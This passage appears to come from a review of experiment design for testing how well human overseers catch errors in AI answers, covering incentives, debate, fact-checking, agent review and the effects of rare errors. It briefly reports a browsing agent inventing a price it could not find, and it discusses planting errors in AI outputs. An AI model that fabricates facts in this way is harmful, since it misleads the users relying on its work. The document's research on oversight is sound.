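The closest equivalent in oversight is to charge for evidence. Suppose each of the 40 AI answers comes with three closed sources, and the overseer pays a set price to open each one. She earns 40 cents per correct decision. Ten answers are wrong, and each source she opens has a 50% chance of exposing an error that the earlier ones missed. Sources never cast doubt on a right answer. She knows all this, and the price is her only cost.

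Before the participant opens any sources, an answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. The first source exposes the error in half of those cases, or 12.5% of the time. Each exposed error turns a wrong decision into a right one, which earns her 40 cents more, so opening the first source is worth 5 cents. If it reveals no error, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to one in seven, and the second source is worth 2.9 cents. After two sources with no error, the chance is one in thirteen, and the third is worth 1.5 cents. She should open the next source if it costs less than it is worth, and stop once she finds an error.

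| Price per source | Sources she should open | Expected detection rate | Expected earnings after paying for sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | up to 3 | 87.5% | $14.43 |
| 2 cents | up to 2 | 75% | $13.50 |
| 4 cents | 1 | 50% | $12.40 |
| 6 cents | none | 0% | $12.00 |

At 2 cents per source, for example, she opens the first source for all 40 answers and the second for the 35 where the first revealed nothing. The 75 sources cost her $1.50, and she can expect to make 37.5 correct decisions, which pay $15.

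These predictions let the experimenter separate two kinds of failure. If overseers open one source at a price of 2 cents when they should open two, they are checking too little. If they open two but catch only 40% of the errors, they are failing to see or understand what the sources show. The test for hidden costs also applies here. Doubling the reward from 40 to 80 cents per correct decision and the price from 2 to 4 cents per source should not change how many sources an overseer opens. If she opens more, she probably finds reading a burden, and the smaller stakes did less to outweigh it. If she opens fewer, she may have been opening some sources out of curiosity.

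The price of evidence should come out of money participants would otherwise take home. *Real Incentives Really Matter* (Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis, 2026) found that hypothetical pay produced slightly more effort than no mention of pay, but far less than real pay, even when the hypothetical sums were enormous. The study tested rewards rather than prices, but an imaginary charge for evidence seems likely to be just as weak.

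Charging for sources gives the experimenter more control than any other remedy, but it is less realistic. Outside the laboratory, reviewers usually spend time rather than money to get evidence. Someone who would spend a minute on a document may balk at a 2-cent fee or, having paid it, may feel she ought to read the document. The fee also applies only to opening a source, which takes much less work than understanding it, so the effort of careful reading remains unmeasured.

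### A shared clock

The experimenter can also limit the total time, so that checking one answer means leaving another unchecked. If the overseer has 40 minutes for the 40 answers and a proper check takes two minutes, she can check only 20. If she picks them at random and accepts the rest, she will catch about half the errors. This is realistic, since many reviewers have more work than they can examine. The experimenter gives up some control over how much each check takes away from the rest, because a fast reader can check more answers and so loses less by checking any one of them.

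A shared clock also gives the overseer no reason to stop working. Raising the pay for every answer by the same proportion increases the value of both the check she performs and the one she skips. In the zero-counting groups, too, total output barely changed; only where it went changed. A clock is therefore best suited to studying which answers people choose to check. For instance, the experimenter could pay more for decisions about medical answers than about trivia and see whether overseers spend more of their time on the medical answers.

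To make people willing to stop, the experimenter can pay them for time spent on something else. Dutcher and colleagues designed an add-on that does this and tested it on sliders with 48 students. In each three-minute round, participants could switch once from the sliders to a screen with tic-tac-toe and word puzzles. Those who spent the whole round there earned $1.19, regardless of how well they played. Time on the sliders reduced this sum, slowly at first and then faster, and the screen showed how much the next five seconds would cost.

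A person who places one slider every five seconds should stay for 40 seconds at 1 cent per slider and 110 seconds at 4 cents. On average, participants stayed for 50 seconds at the lower rate and 86 seconds at the higher one. They took longer than five seconds per slider in the first round, and when Dutcher and colleagues based the prediction on each group's early speed, both groups placed more sliders than predicted, partly because of practice. Still, the higher rate clearly produced more work on a task where pay had previously made little difference.

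An oversight experiment could pay participants by the minute for puzzles on the second screen. At 40 cents per correct decision and an error rate of 25%, a check that always leads to the right decision is worth 10 cents. A two-minute check is worth making if the puzzles pay 4 cents a minute, because it costs 8 cents, but not if they pay 6 cents a minute, because it then costs 12. A flat rate therefore tends to push people to check everything or nothing. The rising cost in the slider experiment avoids this because most people's best choice falls somewhere in between. Paying by the minute does let the experimenter know what a minute of checking costs, but the alternative task is artificial, since employers don't pay reviewers to play tic-tac-toe.

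### Something else to do, or permission to leave

Office workers who stop concentrating usually turn to something on their screens. *Why real leisure really matters* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Schniter, 2014) reproduced this distraction in the laboratory. In its 2 × 2 design, participants earned money individually or as a team, and either could or could not browse the internet. Internet access lowered output under team pay but made no difference under individual pay. Individual pay outperformed team pay in every period when people could browse, but not when they couldn't. This weakness of team pay would not have shown up in a laboratory without internet access.

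The reason is probably that team members bear the whole cost of their own work but receive only part of what it earns. Similarly, in the ball-catching task, when four participants shared 20 tokens for every ball, their clicks fell from 30 to about 17 over ten rounds, while people who kept all 20 tokens still made 32 clicks at the end. An experiment on whether two overseers catch more errors than one faces the same risk, because overseers with nothing else to do may both check every answer, whereas at work each might leave the checking to the other.

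In *The Effectiveness of Incentive Schemes in the Presence of Implicit Effort Costs*, Goerg, Kube and Radbruch (2017) varied what participants could do instead of working. They had 288 people work on screens of five sliders for up to 40 minutes. Some had to stay with nothing else to do, some could browse the internet, and some could leave whenever they liked. In each setting, Goerg and colleagues compared four pay schemes, three of which appear here.

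| Setting | Screens at €0.02 each | Screens at €0.10 each | Screens for a €10 bonus at 100 | Elasticity (the two piece rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to stay | 58.5 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 0.03 |
| Could browse | 38.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 0.35 |
| Could leave | 35.5 | 57.0 | 40.4 | 0.65 |

Nobody completed more than 84 screens, too few to earn the bonus in the bonus column, so that work paid nothing. People who had to stay still did as much of it as those who earned 10 cents a screen. In the fourth scheme, which paid a €5 bonus at 50 screens, people who had to stay averaged 62, even though screens after the 50th paid nothing. Most of those who could leave stopped at 50.

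Goerg and colleagues found that browsing reduced output at the low individual piece rate but had no reliable effect at the higher one. Corgnet and colleagues found no effect under individual pay, so the two results may be compatible. An oversight experiment that pays only one generous rate could therefore make distractions look harmless when they matter a good deal at lower pay.

Browsing is a natural choice for an experimenter who wants to imitate a salaried reviewer, but Dutcher and colleagues note that nobody knows what half a minute of it is worth to each participant, and that short spells on an unfamiliar computer may be worth very little. In oversight experiments, participants who appear to be taking a break may also be looking up the answer or asking a chatbot. Offering only a fixed selection of videos or articles unrelated to the task prevents them from getting this outside help,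 although they may find the selection less tempting.

Letting participants leave early gives effort a larger cost, as it has for a contractor paid by the item. For someone who values her time at $12 an hour, a two-minute check costs 40 cents. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile only if a correct decision pays at least $1.60. But people value their time differently, and the experimenter can't observe those values. People with little else to do will stay longest, so the later decisions will come from an unusual group. The experimenter should count the answers that people leave behind as accepted unread, because dropping them would make oversight look better than it was.

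Giving people an alternative to working also changes what the score measures. Goerg and colleagues first gave everyone five unpaid minutes with the sliders to measure ability. The correlation between this measure and later output was 0.70 among people who had to stay, 0.44 among those who could browse and 0.28 among those who could leave. A developer who wants to know whether people can recognize a certain error should therefore give them ample time and nothing else to do. The developer can then test whether they will bother to look by giving them a second set of equally difficult answers and letting them leave early.

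## Choosing the AI work that people will check

Higher pay and time pressure can change how hard people try, but trying harder improves their scores only if the AI answers contain errors that people can find. A usable set of answers has four properties.

The experimenter needs a reliable answer key, because mistakes in the key look like mistakes by the overseers. Suppose 25% of the AI answers are wrong and the key mislabels 6% of all answers at random. About one in six answers that the key marks as wrong would actually be right, and an overseer who never made a mistake would appear to catch only 84% of the errors.

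Overseers who make an effort must also be able to find the errors. They need enough time and the right resources, such as source documents or a way to run code.

The experimenter has to know how the overseers' knowledge compares with the AI's. Overseers who already know the answers can score well without checking the AI's work, and those who know far too little can only decide whether to trust it. The simplest way to measure the gap is to test the overseers and the AI separately on the same questions.

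Finally, checking should take about as much time and effort as it does in the job the experiment represents. Looking up a date takes seconds, but tracing a fault through unfamiliar code can take an hour, and someone who readily checks a date may not bother to trace the fault.

An overseer can correctly reject flawed work without finding the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on oversight methods records only whether judges reach the right verdict. Their datasets contain long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban (an invented language), with expert notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. With such notes, an experimenter can ask overseers to point to the error and so separate those who found it from those who were lucky.

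### Hard questions answered with a model's help

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where an AI knows more than the participants but less than experts. In this method, called sandwiching, participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and experts then grade the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an answer key instead of experts.

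One experiment used multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU consists of exam questions, many on specialized subjects. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each collection. They answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a language model that was often wrong, and then a different 100 without it.

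| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures leave out one person from each group of five. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply, but they acknowledge that this makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which real overseers rarely see.

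Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and came to doubt that the MMLU results show people can spot a model's mistakes by questioning it. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. The message counts cannot show whether questioning the model helped people spot mistakes, since hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers.

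A rough calculation supports their suggestion. Suppose people either know an MMLU answer or guess among the four options. A score of 57.2% without help then means they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answers to the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those too, they will score 43% + 0.57 × 57.2%, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%, so the gain on MMLU could have happened without anyone detecting an error.

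The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, and participants did better, at 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on QuALITY. One likely reason is that participants could check the model's claims against the story. Several asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up.

Experimenters can limit the role of prior knowledge by recording each person's own answer before revealing the AI's, and by choosing topics that few participants know. In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. They reworded the law and surgery questions and added irrelevant details so that a web search would not find the originals. They then asked experts to confirm that each question still had one clear answer.

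### Judging debates

In debate, two AIs (or people standing in for them) argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the experimenter assigns a single adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) created a knowledge gap by hiding the text from judges. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges on QuALITY questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Before 91% of the debates, judges put the chance of each answer between 45% and 55%, so they started with almost no useful knowledge. They chose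 the right answer after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

Judges could check further by asking for another round, but doing so slightly lowered their score. In a third of their mistakes, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Hiding the story from judges makes the gap in knowledge unusually clear, but it also prevents them from looking anything up, which many real overseers can do.

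Other studies had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when only the debaters had the text.

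More recent studies have let judges rely on what they already believe. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19. They chose claims with plausible false versions, reliable sources and answers that would not soon go out of date, and removed those whose style gave the answer away. The 68 participants judged each claim before and after hearing from the AI. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser (consultancy). Judges who started out right kept their answer only 49% of the time when the single adviser argued for the wrong one.

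Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the basic debate condition, each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in the consultancy condition it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise is statistically significant, but it looks large partly because the debate group started below 50%. If participants had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second choice, their expected accuracy would still have risen by more than half as much. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points given roughly 100 people per condition. Carro and colleagues also inferred the knowledge gap from general benchmarks, without testing the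 debaters alone on these questions.

Debate experiments are useful for comparing ways of informing a judge. They are a weaker test of error detection, because the judge knows that exactly one side is wrong and only has to pick the better case. An overseer who receives a single AI answer has no opponent to point out its weak spot.

### Fact-checking with an AI's assessment

The running example of 40 factual answers is closest to an experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). The experiment used statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labeled as true or false. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. With each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents per correct decision, plus a chance of winning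 $20 that grew with their accuracy.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by following the AI. Their own judgement helped when the AI put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, and they were right on 62% of those statements. But when the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

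Fact-checking meets most of the requirements well. There are thousands of statements, ordinary people can look them up, and the experimenter can separately measure how well people and the AI perform. Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and said they used outside sources for 64% of the statements. But the AI gave a probability instead of an answer, so anyone who wants a detection rate has to count estimates above 50% as "true" and the rest as "false".

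The database is large, but some of its labels may be wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 statements themselves, they disagreed with the label on three and could not determine whether three more were true. The three disagreements give the 6% used in the example above, but the sample is so small that the true share could easily be 2% or 15%. An experimenter who uses only 40 statements can check every label by hand.

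The knowledge gap also changes with each new model. Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4o in 2024. They later estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. Today's overseers may therefore have almost nothing to contribute on items that suited an experiment two years ago, so experimenters should test the current model on those items first.

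### Reviewing an agent's work

AI agents carry out tasks such as browsing websites or writing and running code in many steps, so their overseers have to judge both the result and a long record of how the agent reached it. AISI has asked researchers to find suitable settings for testing people who audit such work, for example by having them look for real vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operated a web browser. In one task, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent made up a youth price when it couldn't find one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right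 answer.

The ground truth is hard to establish for realistic requests like this one. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had planned to mark each judgement as right or wrong, but later realized that "insufficient information" was a reasonable verdict on several tasks. One of them then decided which tasks to accept it for.

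The third study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 77% of the results correctly with it and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference in a study of this size. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. Many participants had redone the task in the browser, and several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life. The study may therefore overstate how well people check agents outside a study.

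Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traded some of this realism for control. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, and in the other two it had a visible failure, which the checks flagged with a comment. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

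Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Because Dissanayake and colleagues knew exactly what was wrong with each program, they could trace where the other attempts had failed. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's own example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

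| What participants did about the silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop came between the first two rows, where people checked, but in ways that couldn't reveal much. Nearly all participants made some additional effort, though the 39% detection rate alone would have made most of them look careless. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix.

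The four families differ in what they let an experimenter control.

| Type of work | Ground truth | Can effort find the errors? | Knowledge gap | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions with a model's help | Existing answer key | Best when there is a text to search | Measured by separate tests | A few minutes of chat |
| Debates | One side is wrong by design | Only through what debaters reveal | Clear if the text is hidden | Reading a short exchange |
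| Fact-checking | Large database, some bad labels | Usually, by web search | Measured, but shifts with each model | Under a minute |
| Agents' web tasks | Often open to dispute | Yes, by redoing the task | Small, since people can do the tasks | About four minutes |
| Agents' code with planted defects | Exact | Yes, with a well-aimed test | Depends on programming skill | About 6 to 11 minutes |

Fact-checking is the most practical choice for a first experiment because it needs no special skills and yields many decisions per hour. Developers who worry about agents will eventually need to test people on code, where checking is slow and people can easily put in effort without learning anything.

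### The AI's own errors and planted errors

Bowman, Agarwal and Grunde-McLaughlin and their colleagues all used errors that a model had made by itself. The Python tasks used planted defects. The false arguments in debates are in effect planted too, because the experimenter tells an AI which side to take. *FindTheFlaws* contains both kinds of error. Its compilers searched for problems that models got wrong, and also prompted models to insert flaws, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. None of these studies compared how often people catch each kind, so the case for using either one rests on argument rather than data.

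Planting errors lets the experimenter show some people a correct answer and others the same answer with an error added. Any difference in how often the two groups reject it must then come from the error. This comparison is harder to make with an AI's own errors, because models tend to fail on more difficult questions. Overseers could then score well by rejecting whatever looks difficult without checking it.

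Collecting the AI's own errors can also take a lot of work. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, someone has to verify about 500 answers to find ten errors.

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make. An experimenter who changes a date in an otherwise correct answer may leave an explanation that contradicts the new date, which an attentive reader will notice. When a model makes its own mistake, the explanation is more likely to support it. Assigning a model a side to argue has a similar weakness. Recchia and colleagues note that a model trained to be truthful may argue poorly for an answer it has been told to defend. In both cases, people would catch more errors in the laboratory than at work.

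An experimenter can test whether planted errors are as hard to catch as the AI's own by including both kinds and reporting a separate detection rate for each. If people catch 60% of the AI's own errors and 62% of the planted ones, planted errors are probably good enough for later experiments that need tight control. If the rates are 40% and 70%, the planted errors are too easy to catch.

### How selection changes the score

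The way an experimenter picks errors can make the result misleading, even if a model made those errors by itself. Suppose half of an AI's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and overseers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. On a random sample of the errors, the detection rate is 60%, as in the running example.

Suppose the experimenter keeps only errors on which several experts agree, and this raises the share of obvious errors to 80%. The detection rate then rises to 78%. If the experimenter instead keeps only errors that an earlier reviewer missed, seven in eight are subtle and the rate falls to about 38%. The AI and the overseers are the same in all three cases.

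Most of the experiments above used a filter like this. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong in 45 seconds but readers with unlimited time got right. Agarwal and colleagues removed statements that were ungrammatical, impossible to settle or likely to change over time, which cut a database of about 80,000 statements to 41,969. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot. Each choice is sensible, but the detection rate applies only to the kind of work that passed the filter.

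Choosing errors because few pilot participants caught them can also make those errors seem harder than they are. If ten people see each of 100 errors, and every error has a 50% chance of being caught, about 17 errors will be caught by three people or fewer through luck alone. If the experimenter keeps those 17 as "hard" errors, new participants will catch about half of them, and the experimenter could mistake the higher catch rate for an improvement in oversight. A second pilot with new people helps show which of the chosen errors are actually hard.

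The number of different errors matters as much as the number of participants. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another, a difference their piloting had not revealed. If detection rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over six tasks estimates the rate for that kind of task in general with a standard error of about 10 points, however many people take part.

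The best way to keep the sample representative is to draw AI answers at random from the work that overseers would see, and to record how many were discarded and why. If a random sample contains too few subtle errors and the experimenter adds more, they can report detection rates for obvious and subtle errors separately, then weight each rate by how common that kind of error is in the AI's ordinary work.

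### Realistic work or a simplified stand-in

Simplified tasks can lead to wrong conclusions even when every item is sound. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues tested an AI's explanations with a common stand-in task, in which people predict what the AI will decide, and with the actual task, in which people make the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Results from the stand-in did not predict results from the actual task.

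Giving participants feedback can have the same effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, discusses a well-known experiment in which laypeople predicted about as well as software whether defendants would reoffend. Unlike judges, those participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In studies without this feedback, people did considerably worse. Bowman, Michael and Agarwal and their colleagues all gave participants this kind of feedback, so their results may also overstate how well people oversee AI. Experimenters can avoid the problem by giving feedback only on practice items.

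Generic tasks still have advantages. They need little training, so differences in expertise interfere less, and the experimenter can change one feature while holding everything else fixed. In a realistic setting, an experimenter who sees a low detection rate may be unable to tell whether the display, the subject matter or the length of the record caused it. Generic tasks also produce far more data. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, half of the participants finished the training, five practice statements and 30 paid ones within 44 minutes, whereas each programmer completed only six tasks, two of them with silent defects.

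The choice of task depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many errors its reviewers miss has to test them on its own AI's work, because no substitute task will give the right number. Someone who wants to know whether source documents help reviewers more than highlighted claims can start by having people check simple facts, where a few hundred participants are enough for a clear answer, and then repeat the comparison on a smaller scale with real work.

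## Deciding how often the AI should be wrong

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong between a quarter and two-thirds of the time. Deployed systems may be wrong far less often. A high error rate gives the experimenter more errors to count, but it also gives overseers more reason to check and leads them to expect mistakes. Someone who catches 60% of errors when a quarter of the answers are wrong may catch a much smaller share when only 1% are wrong.

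### When a check is worth making

Let p be the error rate, q the chance that a check finds an error that is there, and λ what a check costs the overseer in time and effort. She earns a reward γ for each right final decision and loses a penalty β for each wrong one. If she accepts an answer unread, she can expect (1 − p)γ − pβ. If she checks first, she turns a share pq of her decisions from wrong to right, and each of those earns her the reward and spares her the penalty. Checking therefore pays when

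p·q·(γ + β) > λ

Suppose a participant takes 20 seconds to check an answer and values her time at £9 an hour, so each check costs her £0.05. She finds 80% of the errors in the answers she checks, and there is no penalty for a wrong answer. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worth her time only if the reward for a correct answer is above 0.05 ÷ (0.25 × 0.8), or £0.25. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reward must be above £6.25.

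The figure rises further when errors are harder to spot. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word but only about 70% of those that form a different word. Software inspectors working alone find 40% to 60% of errors.

| Error rate | Reward needed if a check finds 80% of errors | Reward needed if a check finds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £0.13 | £0.20 |
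| 25% | £0.25 | £0.40 |
| 10% | £0.63 | £1.00 |
| 5% | £1.25 | £2.00 |
| 1% | £6.25 | £10.00 |

People have the strongest reason to check an AI's answers in experiments where half the answers are wrong. When more than half are wrong, an overseer can be right most of the time by rejecting everything without checking, so she gains less from checking.

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reward large enough to make checking worthwhile is very wasteful. An overseer who accepts 40 answers unread at £6.25 each earns £247.50 on average. Checking all of them raises her expected earnings by £2, which just covers her time.

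The formula also assumes that she never rejects a right answer after checking it. If she wrongly rejects a share f of the right answers, the condition becomes [pq − (1 − p)f](γ + β) > λ. When the AI's error rate is 25%, wrongly rejecting 1% of the right answers makes little difference. When the error rate is 1%, she loses more correct decisions through these rejections than she gains by checking, so no reward would make checking worthwhile.

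### Why better AI makes oversight more expensive

A different payment rule cannot fully solve this problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that with a fixed payment per correct answer, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. It also proves that under any other rule that depends only on which final answers are correct, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy, the required pay still rises without limit as the AI improves, though the proven minimum rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 25% to 1%, the first minimum rises 25-fold and the second about 3.3-fold.

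A penalty large enough to encourage checking can push an overseer's pay below zero, though it seems inexpensive because overseers rarely incur it. A reward of £0.25 and a penalty of £6 would satisfy the checking condition at a 1% error rate, but someone who let two errors through in 40 answers would owe the experimenter £2.50. Yin and colleagues assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which is also normal practice in experiments.

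Their own solution is to plant errors in a known share of the answers and pay the overseer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her effort then depends on the bonus and the share of planted errors, regardless of how good the AI is. Employers could do this in live work. An experiment with a 25% error rate also strengthens the incentive to check, so it may show how people behave when that incentive is much stronger than it is on the job.

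The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". A company might respond by accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) reaches a similar result for investment projects. Better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so the worker must be paid more.

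Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. In the example above, suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time but all its errors fall in a recognizable tenth of the answers. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of £0.63 is enough to make those answers worth checking. An experimenter who copies the AI's overall error rate but scatters the errors at random would make oversight look harder to motivate than it is.

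There is some evidence that people do respond this way. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and told them how good their AI was. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and judged them less accurately than recruiters with a worse AI. People in the fact-checking experiment also spent less time on statements when the AI was certain.

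Overseers can also adjust how long they check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker looking for an error that, if present, takes an average of 5 minutes to find. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, while missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The best checking time is then 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes.

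| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.9 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

This worker is never careless or tired, yet the detection rate falls from 97% to 15% as the AI improves. A low detection rate may therefore be a sensible response to the costs when the AI is rarely wrong. Lijo has tested the model only on an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but it tended to check everything or nothing instead of adjusting gradually.

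### The psychology of rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the experimenter pays nothing per target. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

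Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same pattern when people looked for tools among other objects. Participants knew how common the tools were, and the instructions warned them against answering "absent" automatically. They still missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools when tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of the images. But another group, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. Each group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect of rarity that remained after corrections.

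Later research points to a change in how people decide. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, or how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, or how much evidence they need before they report a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but people needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. In oversight, a shift like this would mean more missed errors and fewer false alarms. Some of it would be reasonable, since a vague suspicion is more likely to be wrong when errors are rare.

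Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When the students knew that 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51% of those images. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because most of them tended to make the same mistake.

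The frequency of each kind of target may matter as well as the total frequency. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 illegal items in a game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who often finds wrong dates might likewise miss an invented source if the AI rarely invents one. An experimenter who raises the overall error rate should therefore keep the mix of errors realistic.

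Most attempts to fix the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Wolfe and colleagues had more success with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback, but these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

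Becker and colleagues instead mixed 50 extra images with targets and feedback into 250 ordinary ones. People found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms, but mostly when those targets resembled the extra ones. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can also help, which fits the checking condition.

Attention also fades over time. Research summarized in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that people detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on and as the signals become rarer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches for targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in the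 classic watch experiments were fleeting, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. An AI answer usually stays in view too, so an overseer whose mind wanders can reread it.

### Whether this applies to text and code

Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per image on average. Checking an AI answer takes much longer, and many overseers can change their decision before submitting it, so hasty key presses should cause few of their misses. Overseers may still miss errors because they expect answers to be right, demand more evidence before rejecting one or decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

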